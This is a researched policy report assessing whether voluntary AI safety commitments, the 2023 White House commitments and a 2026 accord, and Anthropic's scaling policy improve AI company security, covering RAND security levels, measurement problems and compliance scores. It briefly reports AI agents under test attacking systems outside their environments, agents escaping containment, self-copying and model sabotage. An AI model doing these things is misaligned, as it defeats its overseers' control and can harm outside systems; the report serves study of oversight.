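# Do voluntary AI safety commitments and government partnerships improve security at AI companies?

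## What counts as better security, and how it could be measured

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that companies make, often to governments, about how they will build, test and protect their AI systems. A company that breaks one faces no legal penalty. The practice took hold in 2023 among frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

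Some commitments are a few lines in a joint statement, while others are safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They add that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

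A government testing partnership is an agreement under which a state body tests a company's models, often before release. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and the British one is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Meserole (2026) says in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, that many frontier developers have voluntary channels to the US government, including CAISI. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) also share information about threats with each other under a voluntary agreement.

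Whether voluntary commitments and government partnerships make AI companies more secure is a causal question. Answering it requires defining "secure" and measuring the effect, both of which are harder than they seem.

### Four parts of operational security

Operational security is how well a company protects its own assets and controls its own systems. It includes protecting code, data and model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why thieves would want the weights. Training a model takes huge amounts of computing power, data and research, but anyone who copies the weights needs only the model's architecture and modest computing power to run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

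Research know-how is harder to protect. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a valuable technique can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They report that better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so someone who stole such techniques could skip years of work.

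Containment means keeping a running AI system within the limits its operator has set. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. In 2026, several agents under test attacked systems outside their test environments. Meserole divides agent security into four layers: the model, the software harness around it, the environment in which it runs, and the outside tools it can call. Operators can place fixed controls on the environment and tools to limit the damage when the model or harness fails in ways that are hard to predict.

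A company must also control the contractors, cloud hosts and outside code it depends on. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated software supply chain attacks as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported case from April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached an Anthropic model through a contractor's access.

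The last part is detecting and reporting failures, which also determines how much anyone can learn about the other three.

A company's security is distinct from the safety of its model's behaviour, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model may refuse every request for help with a weapon while its weights sit on a poorly guarded server. Voluntary commitments tend to group the two under the word "safety", and testing partnerships often concern what the model can do. Meserole cites one such result, in which a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex "cyber range", a simulated network that UK AISI had built for practice attacks. This test measured the model's skill, not the security of OpenAI's own network. Model behaviour and company security do overlap in containment, since an agent that tries to escape the environment it is confined to is both a behaviour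 problem and a security problem.

### RAND's five security levels

There is at least a scale for measuring how well a system protects model weights from theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, and asked how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system at each level can probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the scale with the resources available to each class of attacker.

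| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but far more access |
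| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could truthfully claim SL2 and have little in place to stop a disgruntled engineer. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, the highest level, was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

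Each level has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures RAND's experts thought a system would need. The SL2 benchmark includes outside security reviews and logs of every sensitive interaction with the weights. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and two independent layers of security, which increase to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts largely agreed about the bottom two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

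So the levels are informed judgements about what would probably work. RAND says that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Counting how many benchmarks a company meets also does not show how secure it is, since it may meet nearly all of them and still lose its weights because somebody left a second copy on a less secure machine.

Companies have since described their security in these or similar terms. Google DeepMind has said that it has SL2 security. xAI has said that its measures would keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, which would put it near SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an article on the AI Lab Watch site, reports that Anthropic calls itself "highly protected" against most attackers. The article argues that SL3 is the right level for current models because criminals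 might steal the weights and publish them.

RAND's researchers have been more guarded. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the measures at the lower levels match good industry practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". They offer their framework as a tool for companies to assess themselves. According to the 2024 study, deciding which real systems meet which requirements is difficult and even controversial. A reader who wants to know a particular company's level therefore has to rely on the company's own claims and RAND's tentative statement about most frontier developers.

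### Four grades of evidence

A claim about security can rest on a promise, a practice the company describes, a practice an outsider has verified, or an outcome. For example, a company may promise to set up the insider-threat programme from SL3, and later state that the programme exists. An auditor may confirm this by visiting, reading the logs and interviewing staff. The outcome is whether insiders steal less.

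These grades are easily confused in public discussion. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, helps distinguish them. It treats requirements, verification of compliance and enforcement as separate elements, and finds that security gaps are more frequent when one of them is weak. A voluntary commitment supplies a requirement, but may not provide for verification or enforcement.

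Mitch and colleagues also give the argument for leaving companies alone. Frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to protect their intellectual property, and many have the money and expertise to do it. But the researchers also point out that if security slows development and competitors skimp on it, a company has reason to skimp too. They rate the security achieved by self-regulation combined with government collaboration as "Low", and by government-enforced standards as "High". These ratings are the researchers' judgement, based on case studies, literature reviews and 17 interviews rather than a count of breaches under each arrangement.

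Promises, descriptions and audits all concern process, meaning what a company does or says it does. When researchers score companies on their published statements, as they have done with the White House signatories, they rely on promises and descriptions, the two weakest grades of evidence. An audit is better evidence, but an auditor can confirm that an insider-threat programme exists without knowing whether it would catch a careful thief. Penetration testing, in which a company pays skilled attackers to try to break in, comes closer to measuring an outcome because it tests whether the defences hold. How much it reveals depends on the attackers' budget and on which systems the company lets them target.

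Outcomes ought to be the best evidence of all, and they would be if outsiders could see them.

### Why incident counts mislead

Suppose two firms each suffer ten security incidents in a year. The first firm detects 80% of its incidents and discloses 90% of those it detects. The second detects 40% and discloses 25%. The number that becomes public is the product of the three figures:

- First firm: 10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 7.2
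- Second firm: 10 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 1

The second firm looks seven times as secure on the public record, though both firms suffered the same number of incidents and the first handles them far better. The second firm would have to suffer 72 incidents before its public count matched the first firm's. The same arithmetic applies to one firm over time. If the second firm signed a commitment, bought better monitoring and began to report honestly, its public count could rise from 1 to 7.2 in a year even if nothing else changed, and a critic would call the commitment a failure.

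Detection rates are unknown, but RAND gives reasons to think they are lowest for the most capable attackers. Most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. An analyst who relies on known cases will therefore underestimate the threat from the most capable attackers more than the threat from the least capable.

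A company can detect a breach and still fail to disclose it publicly. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. This account comes from two anonymous sources in the New York Times report that broke the story, republished by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's summary of the same report, *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024).

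OpenAI's executives did not tell the public or the FBI about the intrusion because they believed that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him, for reasons that he and the company dispute. The company says that his security concerns were not the reason and that it disagrees with many of his claims. The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024, fifteen months after the staff did.

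Anyone who tallied OpenAI's known breaches at the end of 2023 would have missed this one. The company had detected it, so in the calculation above, the public count was zero only because of the disclosure rate. The hacker took know-how but not model weights, so a measure that covered only weights would still miss the theft. The intrusion happened before the first White House commitments of July 2023 but became public a year after them, so researchers could count it as evidence from before or after the commitments, depending on which date they use.

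### Exposure, selection and the missing comparison

Even a complete list of incidents could mislead, because companies do not face equal numbers of attacks. RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and RAND cautions that repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If attempts are independent, a hypothetical famous developer that lets through 1% of serious attempts and faces 200 a year has about an 87% chance of at least one breach that year (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). An obscure developer that lets through 5% and faces 10 has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The famous developer is more than twice as likely to be breached, even though each attempt against it is one-fifth as likely to succeed. Since governments tend to invite famous companies to sign commitments, those companies' greater exposure to attack probably makes commitments look less effective than they are.

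Companies that sign a commitment may already have differed from those that don't, which is called a selection effect. Large developers can afford specialist security staff whether or not they sign anything, so comparing large signatories with small start-ups that haven't signed would wrongly attribute the benefits of that spending to the commitment. A company might also sign because its record is poor and it wants to repair its reputation. Without data on the years before signing, nobody can tell how large the selection effect is, or whether it makes commitments look more or less effective than they are.

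*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from court oversight of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Weak oversight of frontier developers might result from the power of their models or from the companies having designed the commitments themselves. The sample cannot separate these two explanations, so Rost offers his findings as hypotheses.

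Measures of security don't show what a company would have done in the same years if it had made no commitments. The Star reports that by mid-2024 OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency. The White House commitments, the 2023 intrusion, or the growing value of what the company had to protect may have prompted that. RAND observes that developers have always had a commercial motive to secure their models, so some improvement was likely even without commitments.

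A sound study would measure security at companies that signed a commitment and at similar companies that did not, before and after the signing date, and compare the changes. If hired attackers succeeded in 60% of their attempts against both groups at the start, and later in 30% against the signatories and 40% against the others, the signatories would have improved by 30 percentage points and the others by 20. The commitment might explain the 10-point difference. This inference holds only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the commitment, and several years of earlier data would help check that assumption.

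The choice of measure matters as much as the study design. If the same outside team ran identical penetration tests at every company, with the same budget and access, differences in exposure and disclosure would not affect the comparison. RAND's SL3 benchmark already includes similar testing by a well-funded, elite external team that can see the design and code and that tests for insider threats. To count real incidents fairly, researchers would need confidential reports from all the companies under one definition, with the dates of each intrusion and its discovery and an estimate of the number of attempts. They would also have to measure the four parts of security separately, since a company may protect its model weights better while its contractors leak information.

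The remaining obstacle is the industry's small size. About a dozen developers have published a framework, and few comparable companies have not, so one serious breach at one company could reverse the result of a comparison.

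## The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026

AI companies have made two sets of safety promises at the White House. The Biden administration obtained eight commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory a year later. In September 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Researchers have scored all 16 of the earlier signatories on how well they kept their commitments, and the two on security scored lowest of the eight.

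### The security promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text for the September group, covers topics from watermarks on AI-generated images to research on bias.

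Under the commitment on model weights, companies agreed to limit access to people whose jobs require it, to store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. That programme should be consistent with the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. Because this standard is relative, a company that guards its trade secrets badly could guard its weights just as badly and still meet the commitment. RAND's security levels avoid this problem because they are defined by the attackers a system should stop.

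Under the other security commitment, companies agreed either to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who responsibly report weaknesses in their AI systems, or to add those systems to their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay for such reports.

For the companies that signed in July, a scope clause limited all the commitments to models more powerful than any model then released, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. In September the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model, which extended the commitments to smaller developers whose next model might still be weaker than GPT-4. Read literally, neither version covers models the companies already had, so the promise to protect weights did not apply to those of GPT-4, which were presumably among OpenAI's most valuable files in July 2023.

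The security commitments also leave out research know-how, contractors and the disclosure of breaches. In early 2023, before the commitments were made, a hacker took design details from OpenAI's internal forum. The commitments would not have covered that information or required OpenAI to tell anyone about the theft. They address containment only indirectly, through red-teaming, which means testing a model by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. Companies agreed that these tests would examine how models use tools and whether they can copy themselves.

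The White House set no deadlines and appointed nobody to check compliance. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Trump's administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

### Scoring the promises

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first comprehensive check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the White House text, and scored 16 companies on every indicator.

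A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. The researchers collected model documentation, policies and blog posts, used an AI search service to look for more, and stopped at 31 December 2024. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship model.

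Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs independently and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people scoring yes or no will often agree by chance. If they awarded points at random, at the rate of the final scores, they would agree about 50% of the time. On that assumption, the scorers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance ((0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51). Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Scorers could reasonably differ, for example, over whether a company had "empowered" its trust and safety team.

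The companies scored an average of 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple came last with 13.3%. The commitment on watermarking had the highest average, 92.2%, though many companies got full marks by default because they make no audio or image models. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way.

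### Two averages for weight security

Wang and colleagues give two different average scores for the protection of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. They also report that eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and that the best score was 66.7%. Those figures rule out the higher average, because even if all five remaining companies had scored 66.7%, the mean would have been 5 × 66.7 ÷ 16 = 20.8%. The version published in the proceedings of an AI ethics conference contains the same discrepancy.

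The scores for each company explain it.

| Company | Secure environment for weights | Insider-threat programme | Access limited by job | Points out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 3 |
| The other ten | No | No | No | 0 |

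As far as the researchers knew, Palantir did not develop frontier models, so the detailed tables give it all three points by default. With those points, the companies' total is 11 out of 48 (22.9%), and ten companies have zero. The text lists Palantir among the companies with zero, which makes eleven of them and lowers the total to 8 out of 48 (17%). The overall mean of 53.3% also includes Palantir's default points.

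The lower figure is better to quote because Palantir had disclosed nothing about protecting weights. Excluding Palantir gives 8 out of 45, or 18%. It may be right to exclude some of the other ten companies too, because Wang and colleagues criticize the White House for asking companies that largely do not develop models to protect model weights. But Meta and Nvidia, which both scored zero, had their own flagship models that the researchers could assess.

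The number of points is very small whichever average one uses. Among the 15 companies other than Palantir, the researchers found four that described secure handling of their weights, three that limited access by job and one, Anthropic, that had an insider-threat programme. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes such a programme.

### What a zero means

A company that scored zero for weight security may have excellent security and have chosen not to describe it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The White House text asked companies to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures and to report on significant new models, but it did not ask them to publish how they protect weights. A detailed account of those protections could help a thief.

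They reply that every indicator was met by at least one company. If Anthropic can reveal that it has an insider-threat programme, other companies could presumably do the same without much risk. They add that companies which make high-profile promises and advocate transparency should expect outsiders to judge them on what they disclose.

This is a good answer to a company that claims it could not have said more, since a thief learns little from knowing that an insider-threat programme exists without knowing how it works. But it does not show that companies that disclosed nothing lack such programmes. Salesforce, for example, sells insider-threat detection to other businesses. It scored zero because nothing it published showed that it applied the service to its own AI systems, though it may well do so.

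A high score can also overstate a company's security, because it rests on the company's own description. Anthropic earned its point for an insider-threat programme because its safety framework indicated that one existed. OpenAI and Microsoft earned theirs by stating that they had secure research environments and access controls. Nobody inspected any of these. Anthropic missed its third point over wording, because its framework discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically tie them to model weights.

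Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for low scores on bug bounties, because a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Wang and colleagues found an average score of 34.4% on that commitment, with eight companies at zero. Their scoring is harsh here, because it treats setting up new bounties and adding AI systems to existing programmes as separate indicators, while the White House text asked for one or the other. Adobe, for instance, received half marks for adding its Firefly image generator to its existing programme, although it had arguably kept the promise in full. By the wording of the commitment, eight of the 16 companies had kept it. The other eight (Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) had shown no sign of doing so, and their zeros are probably the strongest evidence in the study that companies failed to keep a security promise.

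Companies' own accounts of their compliance are also largely inconclusive. Eight companies had published something about their compliance by the time of the study, and Wang and colleagues disputed several of the claims. Meta counted publicly releasing information about its models as sharing information with governments and other companies, but the researchers required something beyond public disclosure. They viewed Anthropic's tracking page more favorably. It lists each commitment next to the actions the company says it has taken.

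### Did signing change anything?

Wang and colleagues measured what 16 signatories had disclosed at one point in time. They did not score the same companies before July 2023 or any company that had refused to sign, so their results cannot show whether the commitments had an effect.

Their search method widens the gap. For each company and indicator, they asked the search service what the company had done "since the beginning of 2023", half a year before the first companies signed. A practice that began that spring could earn a point even though no promise had prompted it. Apple signed about 18 months after the start of the search period.

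The differences between groups of signatories seem to come more from which companies were in each group than from the effect of making a commitment. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. The two-month gap in signing is unlikely to explain this, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish documents before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

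Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. The Forum has published technical guidance meant partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, so membership may have helped. Membership also earned points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the 30 indicators, both on sharing information. Those two indicators can explain at most 6.7 points of the 34-point gap. Most of the rest could be because the Forum's members are large developers that have specialist staff and regularly publish safety documents.

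On the first anniversary of the commitments, in 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her findings, companies had made progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and on outside reporting of flaws. This evidence also came from the companies and lacked a baseline.

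### Seoul and other ratings

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, so voluntary commitments now extended well beyond the United States. Wang and colleagues group the eight Seoul commitments under three aims: better risk management, accountability for safe development, and openness to outsiders.

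The safety framework is the core of the Seoul commitments. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but much harder to see whether the company follows it. A rater who grades the document is grading a plan, because even an excellent security section describes only what the company intends to do when its models reach a certain level. It doesn't show that the company has done it.

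Other ratings of AI companies share this limit, so on security they mostly show which companies are willing to talk about it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, scores developers every year on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their data, computing power and risks. Wang and colleagues reviewed a range of these ratings and concluded that they almost always find large differences between companies, and that all of them are limited by a lack of information about what happens inside the companies.

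Ratings might still improve security indirectly, by embarrassing the companies at the bottom. There is some evidence that ratings can create this kind of embarrassment. An older index, by the group Ranking Digital Rights, scores technology and telecommunications companies on how they respect users' rights. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2024 study based on internal documents and interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy material. That finding alone does not show that ratings change what companies do, or that such changes lead to fewer breaches.

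### The accord of September 2026

The second White House document followed a summer in which AI agents under test attacked outside systems. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with Trump. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out its four points almost word for word. Each company should:

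1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and that keep them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
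4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight, with reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

These points overlap very little with the security commitments of 2023. They deal with containment, which the earlier text barely covered, and they provide for an outside check. But they don't specifically address stolen weights, disloyal insiders or suppliers, and they don't offer a bounty to outsiders who find flaws. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia have signed both documents, so on paper both sets of promises apply to them.

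The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. It also doesn't require companies to publish the results of their audits, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

Connor Martin used to negotiate security agreements for the government committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable, and enforceable. In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026, republished by Homeland Security Newswire), he compares them with the accord, in which the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin writes that a government lawyer would strike both words from a security agreement because nobody could ever prove that a company had broken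 such a promise. He also finds the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

Martin is right about those two words, but a later sentence in the accord is firmer. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". So the companies did commit themselves, but what they committed to is harder to work out. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, observes in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and offers no way to measure them. In the same article, Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, similarly complains that companies may define safety on their own terms. Wheeler (2026) also argues, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI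 pact is not enough*, that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The accord also has defenders. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a significant positive step because the leaders of "every major American lab" had accepted controls and several layers of audit. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that existing law would punish companies that neglected safety problems. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage has happened, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, likes the idea of independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

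Londono (2026) defends the accord with more reservations in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono considers the accord in many ways a positive step that points towards a standard of self-regulation for frontier AI, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing the technology unanswered.

Even a voluntary promise might carry some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices and might argue that a company that broke a public promise had deceived its customers.

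Such a case might succeed over a plain factual claim, such as a company's announcement that it had hired an auditor when it had not. It would be far harder to prove that a company deceived the public by calling its controls "robust", because the accord does not define the word. The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump set up after the signing to coordinate federal policy, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. That role could make him better informed about the companies' promises, or more reluctant to embarrass an administration that helped to arrange them.

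### Deadlines, and three tests

The accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when members of the task force met the six companies. The broadcaster CNA (2026) reported the dates from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls on models' unexpected access to technical systems |
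| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Wang and colleagues ended their study by recommending that governments make future commitments precise, targeted and publicly verifiable. Those three criteria are a useful test of this commitment.

A precise commitment, in their sense, states a goal and what evidence would show that a company has reached it. The deadlines help with part of this, because it is possible to check whether a company has formed a team or hired an auditor by a given day. The 2023 promise to keep weights somewhere "appropriately secure" offered no such test. But the deadlines apply to setting up teams, audits and standards, and the accord is still vague about what these should achieve. The companies are to have "minimum internal standards" by the end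 of January, but the reported terms don't set the minimum. One company could meet the deadline by requiring that a test agent have no route to the internet, and another by requiring only that somebody review the logs each week.

The 2026 accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments, which gave essentially the same duties to 16 companies with very different businesses. Palantir, for example, promised to protect model weights it may not have had. The accord is addressed to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and only six signed it. Wang and colleagues would accept either a commitment aimed at one layer of the industry, as this one is, or duties tailored to each company. As an example of tailoring, they cite a 2024 White House agreement on sexual images made with AI, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations because they run different platforms. The accord's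 duties are still not closely matched to its signatories, since Nvidia, whose main business is chips, accepted the same four points as OpenAI.

The accord's main strength and main weakness both concern public verification. Under the 2023 commitments, nobody outside the companies was responsible for checking their security. An external auditor who examined the controls would provide better evidence than any company's description of itself, but that evidence would go to the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so even if all six published their results, readers might be unable to compare them. The companies agreed to announce only their plans for introducing controls, not the audit results.

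As a simple remedy, Wang and colleagues suggested that each company publish a report six months after signing on what it had done about each commitment. For the accord, those reports would be due at the end of March 2027, but its reported terms don't include them. The task force is due to deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), but that report need not cover what each company has done.

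Even if all the auditors are in place by the new year, the accord may not be the reason. In mid-September, about two weeks before the signing, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for permanent outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed his company to them. Both firms might therefore have brought in outside evaluators without the accord. Nvidia and Meta would be better tests, since both scored zero on weight security in 2024 and neither took part in the September exchange. If their outside audits began only after they signed, that would be stronger evidence that the accord made a difference.

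## Anthropic's security policy and its leaks

Anthropic emphasizes safety in its public position more than any other frontier developer does, and it came second when Wang and colleagues scored companies on the 2023 commitments. In March 2026, outsiders found two sets of internal material five days apart, both of which Anthropic had accidentally made public. Anthropic had been publishing detailed security promises since 2023, so readers can compare what leaked with what the company had promised to protect.

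### The promises of 2023

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter measures than the one below. Anthropic (2023) loosely based the first version on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed some ability to act and copy themselves without human help.

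At ASL-2, Anthropic committed to defending "model weights and code" against opportunistic attackers. The measures it listed included regular security reviews of suppliers, staff training on configuring systems properly, and ongoing configuration management.

Anthropic's target for ASL-3 was that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could not steal them "without significant expense". Anthropic planned a secure build pipeline, a tamper-resistant process for assembling and releasing software. It also said its policies must aim to enforce security through code and limit "reliance on manual compliance".

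Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its security was inadequate for their abilities. This gave the policy more force than most voluntary commitments have, because poor security would delay the company's own products. But Anthropic alone would judge whether its security was good enough. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four failures to follow the policy in the first year, including a round of model tests that finished three days late. All four concern model testing, not security.

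### Who the stricter standard covers

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 and replaced the detailed ASL-3 measures with the general aim of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It then narrowed the list of attackers that this aim covered.

| Version | In force from | Outside attackers covered at ASL-3 | Insiders covered at ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
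| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Non-state attackers, with some defence against states | An insider-threat programme, with no stated exclusions |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Non-state attackers and untargeted state campaigns, but not states that specifically target Anthropic | "Most" insider risk, but not highly sophisticated insiders working for a state |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | As in version 2.1 | Only "basic" insider risk |

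All three versions also leave out about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

Anthropic changed its insider rule just before putting the standard into effect. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered most insiders. Six weeks later, version 2.2 (2025) defined a basic insider as someone without access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has permanent access, or can request temporary access, counts as a sophisticated insider and falls outside the standard. The standard therefore doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal the weights, even if they are unsophisticated in the ordinary sense.

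Anthropic explains the change in the policy's changelog. One trigger for ASL-3 is a model that could help many people with little training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thinks such people are more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights, so those employees increase the risk only a little. The other trigger is a model that can do a junior AI researcher's work, and in that case Anthropic mainly fears sabotage by the model itself.

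The argument about numbers is weak because a single employee who posted the weights online would give an unguarded model to everyone with the hardware to run it, which is the kind of mass access that Anthropic says it fears. Such a theft may well be less likely than a jailbreak, but Anthropic can patch a jailbreak and could not recall published weights. The exclusion also means that ASL-3 falls short of RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers insiders.

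Later in May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. It had not yet determined whether the model needed the standard, and said it was acting as a precaution. Its accompanying report describes more than 100 new security controls, one of which partly makes up for the narrower insider rule. Employees who want access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission soon expires. Anthropic's practice may therefore be more secure than its standard requires.

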